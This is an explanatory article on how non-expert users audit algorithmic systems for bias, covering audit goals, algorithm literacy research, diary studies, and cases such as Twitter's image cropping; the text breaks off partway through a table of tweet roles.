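# Algorithm literacy and the setting of audit goals by end users

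## End-user audits, audit goals and algorithm literacy

An algorithm audit tests an automated system from the outside. The auditor repeatedly gives the system inputs, such as search terms, photographs or prompts, and examines the outputs to learn how the system behaves and whom it may harm. The method suits systems whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect, including most commercial search engines, social media feeds, chatbots and image generators. Experts carry out most audits, but end-user audits are led by people who use the system and are not technical specialists. Their success depends partly on what they know about algorithms (their algorithm literacy) and partly on whether they can turn a suspicion into a question that a test could answer (an audit goal).

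### Who decides what to test

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) summarise five audit methods that Christian Sandvig and colleagues listed in 2014. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. A noninvasive user audit relies on surveys and similar accounts of what users have seen. A scraping audit sends the system repeated queries under varying conditions, and a sock puppet audit does this through fake accounts that differ in known ways. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire people as testers, often through an online labour market such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Repetition matters in most of these designs because the content that algorithms select changes and is short-lived, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in their overview of the field, *Auditing Algorithms*.

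The list sorts audits by technique. It leaves open who chooses the target, and on that point expert, crowdsourced and end-user audits come apart.

In an expert audit, a researcher, a company team, a journalist or a regulator picks the question. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, describe an auditor who judges a system against specific criteria and reports to the company, the public or an authority. In a Stanford policy brief, Metaxa and Hancock give the example of Latanya Sweeney's study of the advertisements that Google showed beside searches for people's names. Even an expert audit can start with something that surprises a user. Sweeney, a computer scientist, began her study after an ordinary search linked her own name with an arrest record.

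Crowdsourced audits involve many more people but seldom let them make decisions about the audit. Researchers design the study, divide it into small tasks and interpret the results, and the workers often have no clear idea of the audit's direction. In some designs, participants only let a browser extension record what they see. Wu and Xian (2024), in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, call such people passive data contributors and contrast them with users who act as investigators.

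An "end-user audit" is an investigation of an algorithmic system led by its users, who may have no technical training. Michelle Lam and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 with IndieLabel, a tool for auditing software that detects toxic comments. *MonitrLLM* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that people without technical training could lead a large investigation if they had scaffolds for forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and reporting it. Scaffolding, a term from education research, is temporary support, such as prompts, examples or templates, that lets someone do a task they could not yet do alone. It carries a risk of anchoring, in which people stay close to the first example or suggestion they see. Shen and colleagues use a looser term, "everyday algorithm auditing", for the auditing that users do unprompted during ordinary use.

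A user auditor is any user who takes part in an audit, whether alone, with other users or at the request of a company or researcher. The last case can be hard to distinguish from crowd work, because a company may let users choose what to examine, by asking them to "look for anything harmful", or choose for them, by giving them two hundred outputs to rate.

Interest in user auditors comes mostly from the failures of experts. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months removing racial and gender biases from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The people who noticed had lived experience, meaning what a person knows from their own life, identity, work and community. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) generalises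 from such cases to the claim that everyday users quickly detect serious problems that small groups of experts overlook. The cases show that experts miss problems but not how often, and problems that users also failed to notice go unreported. They also explain why practitioners, the people at companies and other organisations who build or evaluate AI systems, have begun to ask users for help.

### The parts of an audit goal

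*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes how formal audits usually proceed. Researchers first formulate an audit question, which then guides which user profiles they simulate and what those simulated users do. An end user who feels uneasy while using an image search does not yet have such a question.

Suppose someone searches for pictures of "manager", scrolls for a while and thinks, "These results look off." An audit goal states which behaviour the auditor will test, in which system, by what comparison, for whose sake, and what result would count as evidence. One possible goal for this user looks like this:

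| Part | Question to settle | A goal for the image search |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which product, under which settings? | One search engine's image results, signed out, from one country |
| Behaviour | What might it be doing wrong? | Showing too few women |
| Comparison | Too few compared with what? | Women's share of managers in that country |
| People affected | Who bears the harm? | Women in management or hoping to enter it |
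| Evidence | What result would count? | Women in fewer than half as many pictures as that share predicts, among the first 100 pictures, on each of five days |

The original remark identifies only the system, and only roughly. "Off" could mean that there are too few women, but it could just as easily mean that everyone is white, or that the women shown are taking notes while a man speaks. Checking each possibility requires counting something different.

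Most of the difficulty lies in choosing a comparison. Suppose 16 of the first 100 pictures show women. If women hold 40% of management jobs in the country, the pictures show women at less than half their actual share, and the condition in the last row holds. If women hold 10% of those jobs, the same 16 pictures overstate their presence. A user who believes that a search engine should show men and women equally would object in both cases. Choosing a comparison therefore requires a judgement about what the system should do, which cannot be made by counting pictures.

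The test also depends on which people the auditor chooses as the affected group. Forty pictures of women, all of them white, would meet the goal in the table but still fail Black women by leaving them out. Setting the evidence threshold beforehand stops the auditor from searching until something looks bad enough.

An audit goal does not need all five parts for every harm. When the programmer Jacky Alciné found in 2015 that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", nobody needed a comparison group to see the problem. Wu and Xian argue that evidence of harm to a single user has value whether or not anyone can replicate it. A full goal is needed to show a pattern, such as a system showing less of one group or treating one group worse than another, because a handful of outputs is not enough to distinguish a pattern from chance.

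### What algorithm literacy consists of

Algorithm literacy means being aware that algorithms are in use, knowing roughly how they work, and being able to judge and respond to what they do. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) is the fullest review of research on it, covering 169 contributions from the social sciences and humanities published between 2000 and 2023. It sorts them along three dimensions taken from an earlier review, *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2025), which first appeared online in 2023. A publication could count under more than one dimension.

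The cognitive dimension, covered by 117 publications, ranges from awareness that an algorithm selects content to an understanding of how it does so. Much of this work concerns folk theories, which are users' informal explanations of an algorithm's behaviour. For instance, some TikTok users believe that the app's main feed suppresses posts connected with marginalised identities. A folk theory may be right, but Gagrčin and colleagues warn that it can also rest on limited or misleading knowledge.

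The affective dimension (79 publications) covers people's feelings about algorithms: appreciation, apprehension, aversion, or resignation at being unable to influence them. Researchers in this area do not treat any of these feelings as the correct one.

Only 40 publications in the review dealt with behaviour. Users may shape their feeds to fit their own values, comply with recommendations they dislike, withdraw from the system, or game it, for example by misspelling words to slip past automated moderation. Most of the studies describe how people cope from day to day but don't check whether the coping works. Coping also differs from auditing, because a user can learn to get better recommendations without finding out whether the system treats other people unfairly. The review's evidence stops in 2023 and concerns feeds, search and other online platforms, so it is uncertain how much of it applies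 to chatbots and image generators.

People learn most of what they know about algorithms through use. They reflect on an algorithm when a recommendation is surprising or wrong for them. Heavy users have more of these experiences, though heavy use does not guarantee understanding. Many young people adapt to an algorithm skilfully but cannot explain what they have learned. People with money or a cause at stake, such as influencers, gig workers and activists, learn most deliberately. They seek out information, watch their metrics and sometimes run controlled comparisons, posting two versions of something to see which reaches more people.

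People also learn about algorithms from others. Friends who compare news feeds discover what each of them is not seeing. Company blogs, journalists and self-appointed experts on YouTube offer explanations of varying quality. Formal teaching is rarer, and few researchers have evaluated it. Gagrčin and colleagues nevertheless report encouraging results, including those from an eleven-session after-school programme in which students experimented with the platforms they already used.

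The review connects these ideas using David Kolb's theory of experiential learning, in which a person has a concrete experience, reflects on it, draws a general conclusion and then tries the conclusion out in a new situation. The last step resembles a small audit. But a person who goes through the cycle alone may only confirm their first impression. Gagrčin and colleagues compare the situation with driving, where people learn the rules of the road from an instructor and become good drivers through practice, but users of algorithmic media tend to practise without being taught the rules.

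### Self-ratings and test scores

Of the publications in the review, 102 studied subjective literacy, meaning how users think about algorithms, and 15 measured users' knowledge against facts. Fewer studies do the latter because companies keep their algorithms secret and change them often, so even researchers cannot say exactly what a correct answer would be. The studies that do test people ask only about undisputed points, such as whether a feed is personalised or whether algorithms are free of bias.

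Research on AI literacy, a neighbouring field, shows how much it matters whether researchers measure literacy by self-rating or by test. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced a test called AICOS, distinguishes what people know from the "feeling of knowing". Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The correlation was .055 (95% CI −.047 to .156), so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. By contrast, AICOS scores correlated at .58 with scores on another knowledge test, so the tests seem to measure something in common.

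The pooled figure calls for some caution because all three studies came from one research programme, used the same family of questionnaires and recruited German-speaking adults. The largest also reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. Work with a different population found a similar, though less stark, pattern. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) gave teachers 15 statements about their own competence and 25 multiple-choice questions, most of them set in classroom scenarios. Verí reports that correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from .07 to .24.

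Self-rated and tested algorithm literacy differ so much partly because they measure different things. A person can feel at ease with a product they use all day and know little about how it ranks content. People also need some knowledge to notice what they do not know. Someone who has never heard that advertisers pay for the top places in search results has no reason to rate themselves lower for not knowing it.

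Population surveys show the same gap on a larger scale. In Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), based on surveys that the UK communications regulator ran in 2024, 85% of internet users said they knew that algorithms tailor what they see online. Ofcom also showed search engine users a page of Google results for "walking boots" and asked why the four links marked "sponsored" appeared at the top. Only 51% correctly answered that the sole reason was that companies had paid for the position. About four in ten were confident that they could recognise advertising but answered incorrectly.

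Ofcom repeated the exercise in autumn 2025, when it surveyed 7,533 adults. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 81% were confident they could recognise advertising, while ISPreview, a British broadband news site, reports that 52% identified the sponsored results. Because the method changed between the two years, the one-point increase is not evidence of progress. Price (2026), in *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*, notes another contrast in the same research, in which 89% knew that companies collect their data but 31% could identify how. Recognising a paid link is a narrow test of algorithm literacy and does not test auditing skill, but about half the public misreads these links even though they are plainly labelled.

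Which groups know more about algorithms depends on the measure. The studies that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed found greater awareness of algorithms among men, younger people and the better educated. In Ofcom's 2024 search test, 37% of people aged 16 to 24 answered correctly, compared with 59% of those over 65, and the older group also knew more about how companies gather data. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026) describes the younger generation's apparent lead as one of confidence rather than knowledge.

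The gap between education levels looks more reliable. In *Algorithmic personalization*, Moravec, Hynek and colleagues (2025) scored the answers of 1,213 Czech respondents from 0 to 1. According to Reporterzy.info, men aged 35 to 44 with higher education scored 0.812, while people with vocational education scored between 0.661 and 0.672. The scale measures both understanding and a feeling of control over what one sees, so some of the difference may again reflect confidence.

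Earlier surveys asked the more basic question of whether people understood that something was choosing their posts. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) reported a 2018 Pew Research Center finding that most American adults on Facebook did not properly understand why particular posts appeared in their feed. By Ofcom's figures, general awareness is no longer the main thing missing, at least in Britain.

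Greater knowledge of algorithms does not reliably lead people to do more. *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of young adults in the United States, found that those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it. This kind of survey cannot establish that the knowledge caused the inaction, but the result counts against assuming that a literate user will become an active auditor.

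### Three kinds of knowledge

The word "literacy" tends to run together three things that a user auditor might know, and they come from different places.

Users who understand how algorithms work know that the results of a search for "manager" can depend on location, past searches and the day. This knowledge helps them specify the system and rule out mundane explanations for what they see. Most literacy measures are designed to assess this kind of knowledge. The scales that Gagrčin and colleagues describe cover topics such as content filtering, the data that algorithms use and some ethical issues, but do not appear to require anyone to design a comparison.

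Knowing how to run a fair test is a separate skill, closer to what a science class teaches. The auditor changes one thing at a time, repeats the search, and looks for results that would prove the suspicion wrong. Sock puppet audits follow this logic when researchers create two accounts that differ only in, say, the stated age. Without this skill, a user can notice a real problem but blame the wrong cause. Wu and Xian warn that a user who attributes a decision to an irrelevant feature may send engineers looking in the wrong place.

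Another kind of knowledge concerns how social bias appears, including which stereotypes exist, what form they take in a picture or a sentence, and why a result that looks neutral to one person insults another. Much of it comes from lived experience, though people can also learn it from others. The captioning team had ample technical knowledge and presumably knew how to test software, but it had no one who would think to try a picture of a mosque. A worshipper might spot the error at once but not know how to find out how often it happens.

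Critical AI literacy means understanding how AI systems function as well as their social and ethical effects. It combines knowledge of algorithms with knowledge of bias, but does not obviously include testing. Verí describes a recent 26-item test, tried on 800 adults in Israel, that separates these kinds of knowledge more clearly. It covers technology, users and society, and for each it asks about facts, procedures and how to tell whether a claim is sound. People who scored higher on the questions about judging claims, or on those about society, trusted generative AI less. Because the test is a quiz, a person may pass it without being able to test an AI system themselves.

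These distinctions affect what help to offer, because a lesson on ranking systems will not teach users to hold other factors constant, and a template for fair comparisons will not tell them which groups to compare. Researchers disagree about how to address gaps in users' knowledge and skills. Shen and colleagues argue that users can surface harmful behaviour whatever they know about the underlying algorithms, especially when people with different experiences work together. A second view is that users should be taught before they set goals, which fits the interest in building young people's critical AI literacy described in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025). Wu and Xian would instead put the guidance inside the auditing tool, as *WeAudit* (2025) also does, so that users get prompts and examples while they work out what to test.

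## How an audit starts from a vague suspicion

The case for helping users depends on how far they get without help. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) was the first in-depth study of how ordinary users find harmful behaviour in algorithmic systems and interpret it. The study involved 23 people and ran from November 2020 to February 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

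Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while using Google Images. The researchers asked them to find pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. They chose these tasks because they expected skewed results. The librarians, for example, were mostly white women, and the "thugs" were mostly Black men. After each search, participants said whether the results seemed biased in a harmful way and why. They then made up their own searches.

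Over the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms in any online system. Each entry had a screenshot, a short description, an explanation of why the behaviour might be harmful and to whom, and a note on how the participant found it. The researchers encouraged them to send in cases they were unsure about. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops to discuss some of the anonymised entries and write a joint report on one of them.

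The participants were probably more alert to bias than most users. The researchers prioritised applicants from marginalised groups, and no applicant described themselves as "very conservative". The opening tasks also drew attention to stereotypes in pictures, which DeVos and colleagues think may have influenced what participants reported later. So the study is better evidence of how people search for bias when asked than of how often they would start unprompted.

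The researchers used the interviews, diaries and workshops to build a model with three stages. In search inspiration, a person gets an idea of where to look. In sensemaking, they interpret what the system returns and judge whether it shows a harmful bias. Remediation covers whatever they do about it or want others to do, such as changing their search terms, warning friends or putting pressure on the company. The user's prior knowledge and beliefs affect every stage, as do the product's features.

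### What sets off a search

Some searches began when a participant noticed a pattern on the screen. One participant typed "nagging" and kept seeing "wife" among the autocomplete suggestions. Another noticed that Facebook offered "beautiful" as a ready-made reaction to a story only when the story showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. The layout of a product affects which patterns people can see. Google Images displays many pictures in a grid, and one participant spotted a wedding that didn't look Western and only then remarked that all the others did. People can't compare results this way when a chatbot gives a single answer.

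Other searches began when a result clashed with what the user expected. One Twitter user reported an advertisement for entertainment news because they followed no celebrities. A surprise like this shows that the user's picture of the system was incomplete, but not that the system harms anyone. Results can also be better than the user expected. One participant searched for "cooks" and then "cooking", expecting to see mostly women at home. The results did not show this, and the participant concluded that they were fine.

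Participants also drew ideas from memories of bias they had encountered elsewhere. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to return mostly men. Another searched for "image of a maid" while thinking of *The Help*, a film in which Black women work as maids. A third tried "gamer" after conversations with their partner about how male the video game community is.

These starting points leave different amounts of work to do. A user who remembers a bias already has a behaviour to look for and a group it might harm, which is a good part of an audit goal. But they may also take the bias as confirmed too easily. DeVos and colleagues saw participants search for a term because they expected a bias, then decide with little or no evidence that they had been right. A surprised user runs less of that risk, but still has to work out what the problem is and whom it affects.

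### Why the stages run in no fixed order

The stages usually occur in the order given, but any of them can follow any other, partly because people interpret results by searching again. One participant could not judge the pictures for "good neighborhood" until they had compared them with those for "bad neighborhood". Participants who saw only women nagging tried "nagging man" and "men nagging other men", but still could not get pictures of men who nag. They were trying to repair the results, but their failure was also evidence of how strongly the search engine linked nagging with women.

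Users can try to correct for a bias before they see any results. When the researchers asked one participant to find a picture of a wedding, she immediately typed "lesbian wedding" because she was sick of seeing straight ones. People who work around a bias this readily may never collect evidence of it.

Discussing what a platform should change also led participants back to sensemaking. They often reinterpreted what they had seen, asked whether it was really bias, and noticed information they lacked. This makes sense because proposing a fix requires saying what the results should look like, which requires a comparison. Some participants wanted pictures to match the real population, while others wanted every group to appear regardless. People can miss this disagreement if they agree only that the results look wrong.

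A user may reasonably settle on an audit goal only after several rounds of searching, but the searches that suggested the goal cannot also test it. For example, someone who notices after an hour that elderly people are missing from pictures of couples needs to decide what would count as evidence, then run new searches to find out whether they are consistently missing.

### What the diary entries contained

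Twenty-two participants submitted 160 reports, between 4 and 15 each. The researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30, so the average participant, who submitted just over seven, received no payment for at least one. Seventy-four reports came from everyday use of a system and 86 from active searching.

DeVos and colleagues also recorded whether each report contained evidence or a suggestion that an algorithm was involved, and whether its author considered the behaviour harmful. They give the number of reports that met each criterion and the number that met both. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

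| | Called harmful | Not called harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm shown or suggested | 77 | 7 | 84 |
| No sign of an algorithm | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Total | 126 | 34 | 160 |

Nearly four in five reports described a harm, but only about half connected what had happened to an algorithm, and slightly fewer than half did both. An audit needs at least these two elements. A user who doesn't make the connection to an algorithm might be objecting to something that another person wrote or an advertiser chose. If the report describes no harm, the user may have found only an oddity, as when a participant searched for "machine learning developer" and got abstract images instead of people.

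The gap between 126 and 84 is partly due to the instructions. Participants had to explain why a case might be harmful, but the diary had no matching question about whether an algorithm was responsible. Some of the 49 harmful cases with no sign of an algorithm may well have involved one. The researchers also did not test whether the suspicions counted in the 77 were true.

One participant searched Google for images of romantic couples and praised the mix of cultures, but objected that the only picture of a biracial couple showed just their hands, that there were no middle-aged or elderly couples, and that the only same-sex couple came from a preview of a Hallmark film. In this careful entry, the participant identified the system, the behaviour and the people affected. But they made three separate complaints, and did not state how many pictures they had looked at or how many older couples should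 have appeared. To turn the entry into an audit goal, they would have to pick one complaint and decide what share of the pictures would be fair, how many pictures to count, and on how many days.

Without such a standard, participants drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. When they spotted one or two pictures of a particular type of person, they sometimes decided that the group was badly under-represented, and sometimes took the pictures as proof that the group was represented and the search was unbiased.

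### Explanations that users could not rule out

Ten of the participants said they found it hard to tell whether bias was present at all. One admitted that they "really didn't have any solid evidence, it was just a feeling". Sometimes participants were unsure what a picture showed. One looking at results for "beautiful woman" saw nobody who appeared to be transgender, but recognised that appearance does not settle a person's gender, a doubt that repeating the search would not have resolved.

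More often the doubt concerned the cause. Four participants thought that Google intended the results, six thought that a neutral algorithm was reflecting its data, and eight thought that the system was targeting them individually. In the workshops, where people had to judge someone else's report, these rival explanations became harder to ignore:

- One diary entry described a search for "pretty ear piercings" that returned only white women. A workshop member wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement, in which case they might simply show that company's customers.
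- Another concerned YouTube, which kept recommending game design videos featuring or aimed at men. The group wanted to know the user's age and gender, whether personalised advertising was switched on, whether they had used a private window, and what they usually searched for.
- A third described pictures of disability that showed mostly canes and wheelchairs. The group could not separate the work of developers from the effect of other people's searches, and concluded that several causes might be operating at once.

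A user can check some of these alternatives. Looking for a "sponsored" label would help with the earrings, though many people misread such labels. Repeating a search in a private window removes some of the effect of past behaviour. But users have to think of an alternative before they can check it. The group discussing the YouTube case talked about it at length before the questions on their report form led them to consider what information was missing.

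Researchers can rarely find out how many users' suspicions are wrong, but Reddit is an exception. It widely uses shadowbanning, hiding a user's posts from everyone else without telling them, and a bot on one of its forums tells anyone who posts there whether they are banned. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 posts to this forum over a decade and found that 96.6% came from users who were not banned. They also asked 500 such users why they had suspected a ban. The most common sign, named by 16%, was less engagement than expected, and some people pointed to technical faults that a ban could not have caused.

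The Reddit figures show that a clue is weak when it has common innocent causes. Most posts that get little attention are just not very popular. But the figures don't show that 97% of all suspicions about algorithms are false. Posting on the forum takes little effort, so some people may have been curious rather than convinced, and worrying about one's own account is different from noticing a stereotype in public search results.

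More data does not solve this problem by itself. Many users who suspect suppression compare one account's views with another's. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested this comparison in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. They recorded hourly view counts, adjusted for each account's follower count, for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. When they treated every hourly count as a separate piece of evidence, pro-Palestine videos seemed to reach fewer people than pro-Israel ones, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead.

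The hourly counts for a single video are nearly identical, so half a million of them contained far less information than their number suggested. The pro-Palestine accounts were also 3.6 times larger at the median, which lowers views per follower, and they posted mostly in Arabic. Their videos entered the data within an hour of posting, compared with 128 hours for the other side's. With only a few dozen accounts per topic, Ibrahim and Girmay cannot rule out modest suppression. A creator who compares their own views with a rival's has the same problems and far less data.

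### When each user sees a different system

Two people using a public image search can enter the same words and compare their results. Personalised feeds and assistants make such comparisons much harder, because users see only their own outputs and cannot tell what another person would have seen.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, set out the difficulty formally. A feed chooses posts using signals about the user, *S*, such as age or location, and the user's history, *H*. The history consists of what the feed showed earlier and how the user responded, so the feed's past choices help to determine its later ones. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a user's age changes the share of toxic posts, *Y*. The auditor needs the difference

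E[*Y* | *S* = 55, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = 25, π],

where E is the average outcome and π is the way the user behaves, which must be the same in both terms. Two friends aged 55 and 25 who compare their feeds differ in age but also in what they like, follow and ignore. Any gap they find mixes the feed's response to their ages with its response to their behaviour.

Just after the 2024 US presidential election, Morosini and colleagues had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on X, using 14 invented personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some differed from the rest in age, gender or location. These differences mostly had no detectable effect when averaged over all personas. They did affect particular personas, sometimes in opposite directions, and significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance. A user could therefore be right that their age affects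 their own feed even though a large audit finds no average effect, but they could not show it with only one account and one history.

Users of AI assistants may also not know what history the assistant is using. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory from the conversations of 80 users. In 96% of cases, they found no request from the user to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed requests worded differently. Users can open and delete these entries, but many do not seem to know to look for them. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people with and without technical backgrounds said they were unsure how a chatbot's memory worked, and one doubted whether the chatbot had a memory.

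The same question can get quite different answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste identical prompts into their own accounts, then ran the prompts on the same models without any user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. The design cannot separate the effect of memory from other differences between a chat product and the underlying model, and both models are now old. But the results show that getting a harmless reply to someone else's prompt does not refute that person's report. Switching memory off makes a test easier to repeat, but the auditor is then no longer testing what people encounter in daily use.

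Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, concludes from such findings that auditing has to happen during the interaction. Unlike a recommender system, which selects from existing items, a generative system composes new ones. Personalisation also changes the whole range of what it might produce, so there is no single, stable behaviour to test. Cha adds that members of the same group can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and that one person's view can change. Someone might at first welcome recipe suggestions from their own culture and later see them as stereotyping. Cha would let users mark a harmful moment as it occurs, explain it if they wish, and adopt, reject or revise other people's descriptions of similar experiences.

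This is a position paper, and Cha did not test the proposal with users. It also excludes slurs and openly abusive replies, which auditors can still look for with fixed prompts. Marking a reply would preserve the context that the workshop groups lacked when they read other people's diary entries. But it would not provide a comparison, since the user still would not know whether anyone else gets such replies or what in their own history led to this one.

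To find that out, users would have to pool their conversations along with details such as age, gender and saved memories. Cha warns that this disclosure burdens some people more than others. Users whose views differ from a system's defaults have more to correct, and may have to reveal more about themselves to correct it. Many of them belong to the marginalised groups whose experience makes end-user audits worth running.

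## The view that experience and group effort can make up for missing knowledge

Several arguments support the claim by Shen and colleagues that users, especially in groups, can surface harmful behaviour without knowing how the algorithm works. One is that outside experts usually have to work from inputs and outputs too, and recognising a harmful output depends more on knowing the people it harms than on knowing machine learning. Another is that some harms appear only in use, because people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee or because norms change after its release. Neither a product team nor hired crowd workers can test all of these situations in advance. Crowd workers carry out set tasks away from their everyday use of technology and may not resemble the people who use the product.

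Users do not need a correct theory of how an algorithm works to begin auditing it. Even a false folk theory gives them something to try and can lead to a useful test if somebody runs it and reports the result. In a group, one member can test another's theory.

The claim is about noticing a problem and bringing it to other people's attention. Showing how often the problem occurs, or what causes it, is harder, and the evidence that users can do this without technical help is weaker.

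### Fifteen everyday audits

Shen and colleagues began with a few high-profile cases that at least one of them already knew, then used keywords from these to search news sites and social media for more. They collected 15 cases in areas such as search, translation, advertising and credit. In one, Google Maps users found that searching for a racist slur took them to the White House while Barack Obama was living there. In another, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for some other countries.

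The cases vary along three dimensions. Algorithmic expertise is how much the users know about algorithmic systems. Collectiveness is how much they work together, regardless of how many take part. Many users of the travel site Booking.com investigated the same oddity in its hotel ratings, for example, but they had almost no way to talk to one another. Organicness is the extent to which users start and steer the audit themselves, and it can change during the audit. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen built ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled people in uploaded photographs, to expose the biases of a well-known image dataset. Users then chose which pictures to try and compared the results on social media.

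The expertise dimension reveals a weakness in the claim. Judging by Shen and colleagues' descriptions, researchers or technology professionals started nine of the 15 audits. They were using the products in ordinary ways, but they had more expertise than most users.

Shen and colleagues can reply that such discoveries seldom came from technical training. Safiya Noble, a professor of information studies, was looking for activities for her stepdaughter and nieces when a search for "black girls" returned pornography. Joy Buolamwini needed face-analysis software for an engineering project and found that it would not recognise her face unless she wore a white mask. Anyone in their position could have noticed these problems. But Buolamwini then used her expertise to measure the disparity in how accurately commercial products classified faces of different genders and skin tones, which most users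 could not have done.

### From one cropped photograph to shared tests

Twitter used to crop large pictures automatically to fit the preview in a tweet. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the video-conferencing program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face, and posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, whose skin is lighter.

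Madland suspected that skin colour was the reason and posted the picture again with the two sides swapped. The preview still showed Madland, so the crop did not simply favour one side. Another user then put Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a very long picture, with enough blank space between them that the preview could hold only one face. McConnell appeared whichever end he was on. Someone pointed out that McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one, and suggested that the algorithm might be selecting for red. When the ties were swapped, McConnell still appeared. Over the following days, users varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

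Together, these users defined most of an audit goal: a system (Twitter's preview), a behaviour (leaving someone out), a comparison (two people in the same picture) and an affected group (people with darker skin). They also changed one thing at a time, which is the main rule of a fair test. They did not need to know how the algorithm worked to do any of this, and the mistaken theory about ties made the evidence stronger.

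But nobody agreed in advance on what would count as evidence. The best-known test used two faces that differed in more than skin colour, and people had more reason to post a striking result than a dull one. One user pointed out that a smile or glasses might explain the result, and suggested comparing lightened and darkened versions of the same face. Another wrote a program that tweeted photos of pairs of men, one who identified as Black and one as white, in a standard layout. This was close to a formal audit, but few users could have written the program.

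Knowledge from inside the company also helped. A Twitter engineering lead joined the discussion to say that the cropping did not use face recognition, and the company later explained that the algorithm predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Twitter's own bias tests before release had missed the problem. The company apologised, and removed the algorithm in May 2021. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, add that the users' tests inspired a formal analysis that measured how differently the model treated racial and gender groups.

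A user had complained about the same algorithm earlier, in January 2019, when the news site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men and the preview cut off both women's heads but neither man's. The few people who replied mostly argued over whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame, and hardly anyone ran a test. The people who started the two audits had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more attentive to race in 2020, and that the face-pair test was easy to imitate, but they don't reach a firm conclusion.

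This contrast shows why the 15 cases cannot establish how often user audits succeed. A search of news and social media mostly finds the audits that spread, and an audit may spread for reasons unrelated to how serious the harm is. Shen and colleagues say that their collection is not comprehensive and describe their account of how such audits unfold as "untested assumptions". The diary study by DeVos and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because they recruited participants before anyone knew what they would find and still received 160 reports. That suggests that users can produce plenty of candidates for an audit without fame or a following, but it does not show that the reports describe real problems.

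### Why attention and proof can come apart

Shen and colleagues think that collective audits have more impact. Their two ratings cases support this but also show that an audit can have a large impact without proving anything.

Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave 2.5. Individual guests tried other combinations of marks and used the text of their reviews to warn readers that the score was wrong. A researcher who had run into the problem as a guest then confirmed it in a formal audit. The case got little publicity, though Booking.com later lowered its minimum score to 1.

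From about 2011, small business owners reported that Yelp's filter hid their good reviews and displayed bad ones after they turned down calls from its advertising sales staff. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums, where some participants proposed a different explanation, that the filter treated reviewers with no profile picture or few friends as less trustworthy. Some reviewers posted reviews to see whether they would appear. The dispute drew wide press coverage and led to lawsuits, which failed. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of scientific evidence.

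The Booking.com guests could prove their point because each of them controlled every input and saw the result immediately. Business owners on Yelp could not choose when the sales team called or who reviewed them. Owners whose reviews stayed the same after they refused to advertise also had little reason to join the forum, so they were missing from it, and adding more owners with the same complaint would not have corrected for that.

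### Who does what in a large group

To study how people divide the work of auditing, Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about audits of four systems, namely Twitter's image cropping, ImageNet Roulette, the Apple Card, and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as classical paintings and often made people of colour look white. They sorted 1,800 of the tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

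| Role of the tweet | Cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: suggests a cause or a test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Collecting evidence: shows a result or tells of an experience | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
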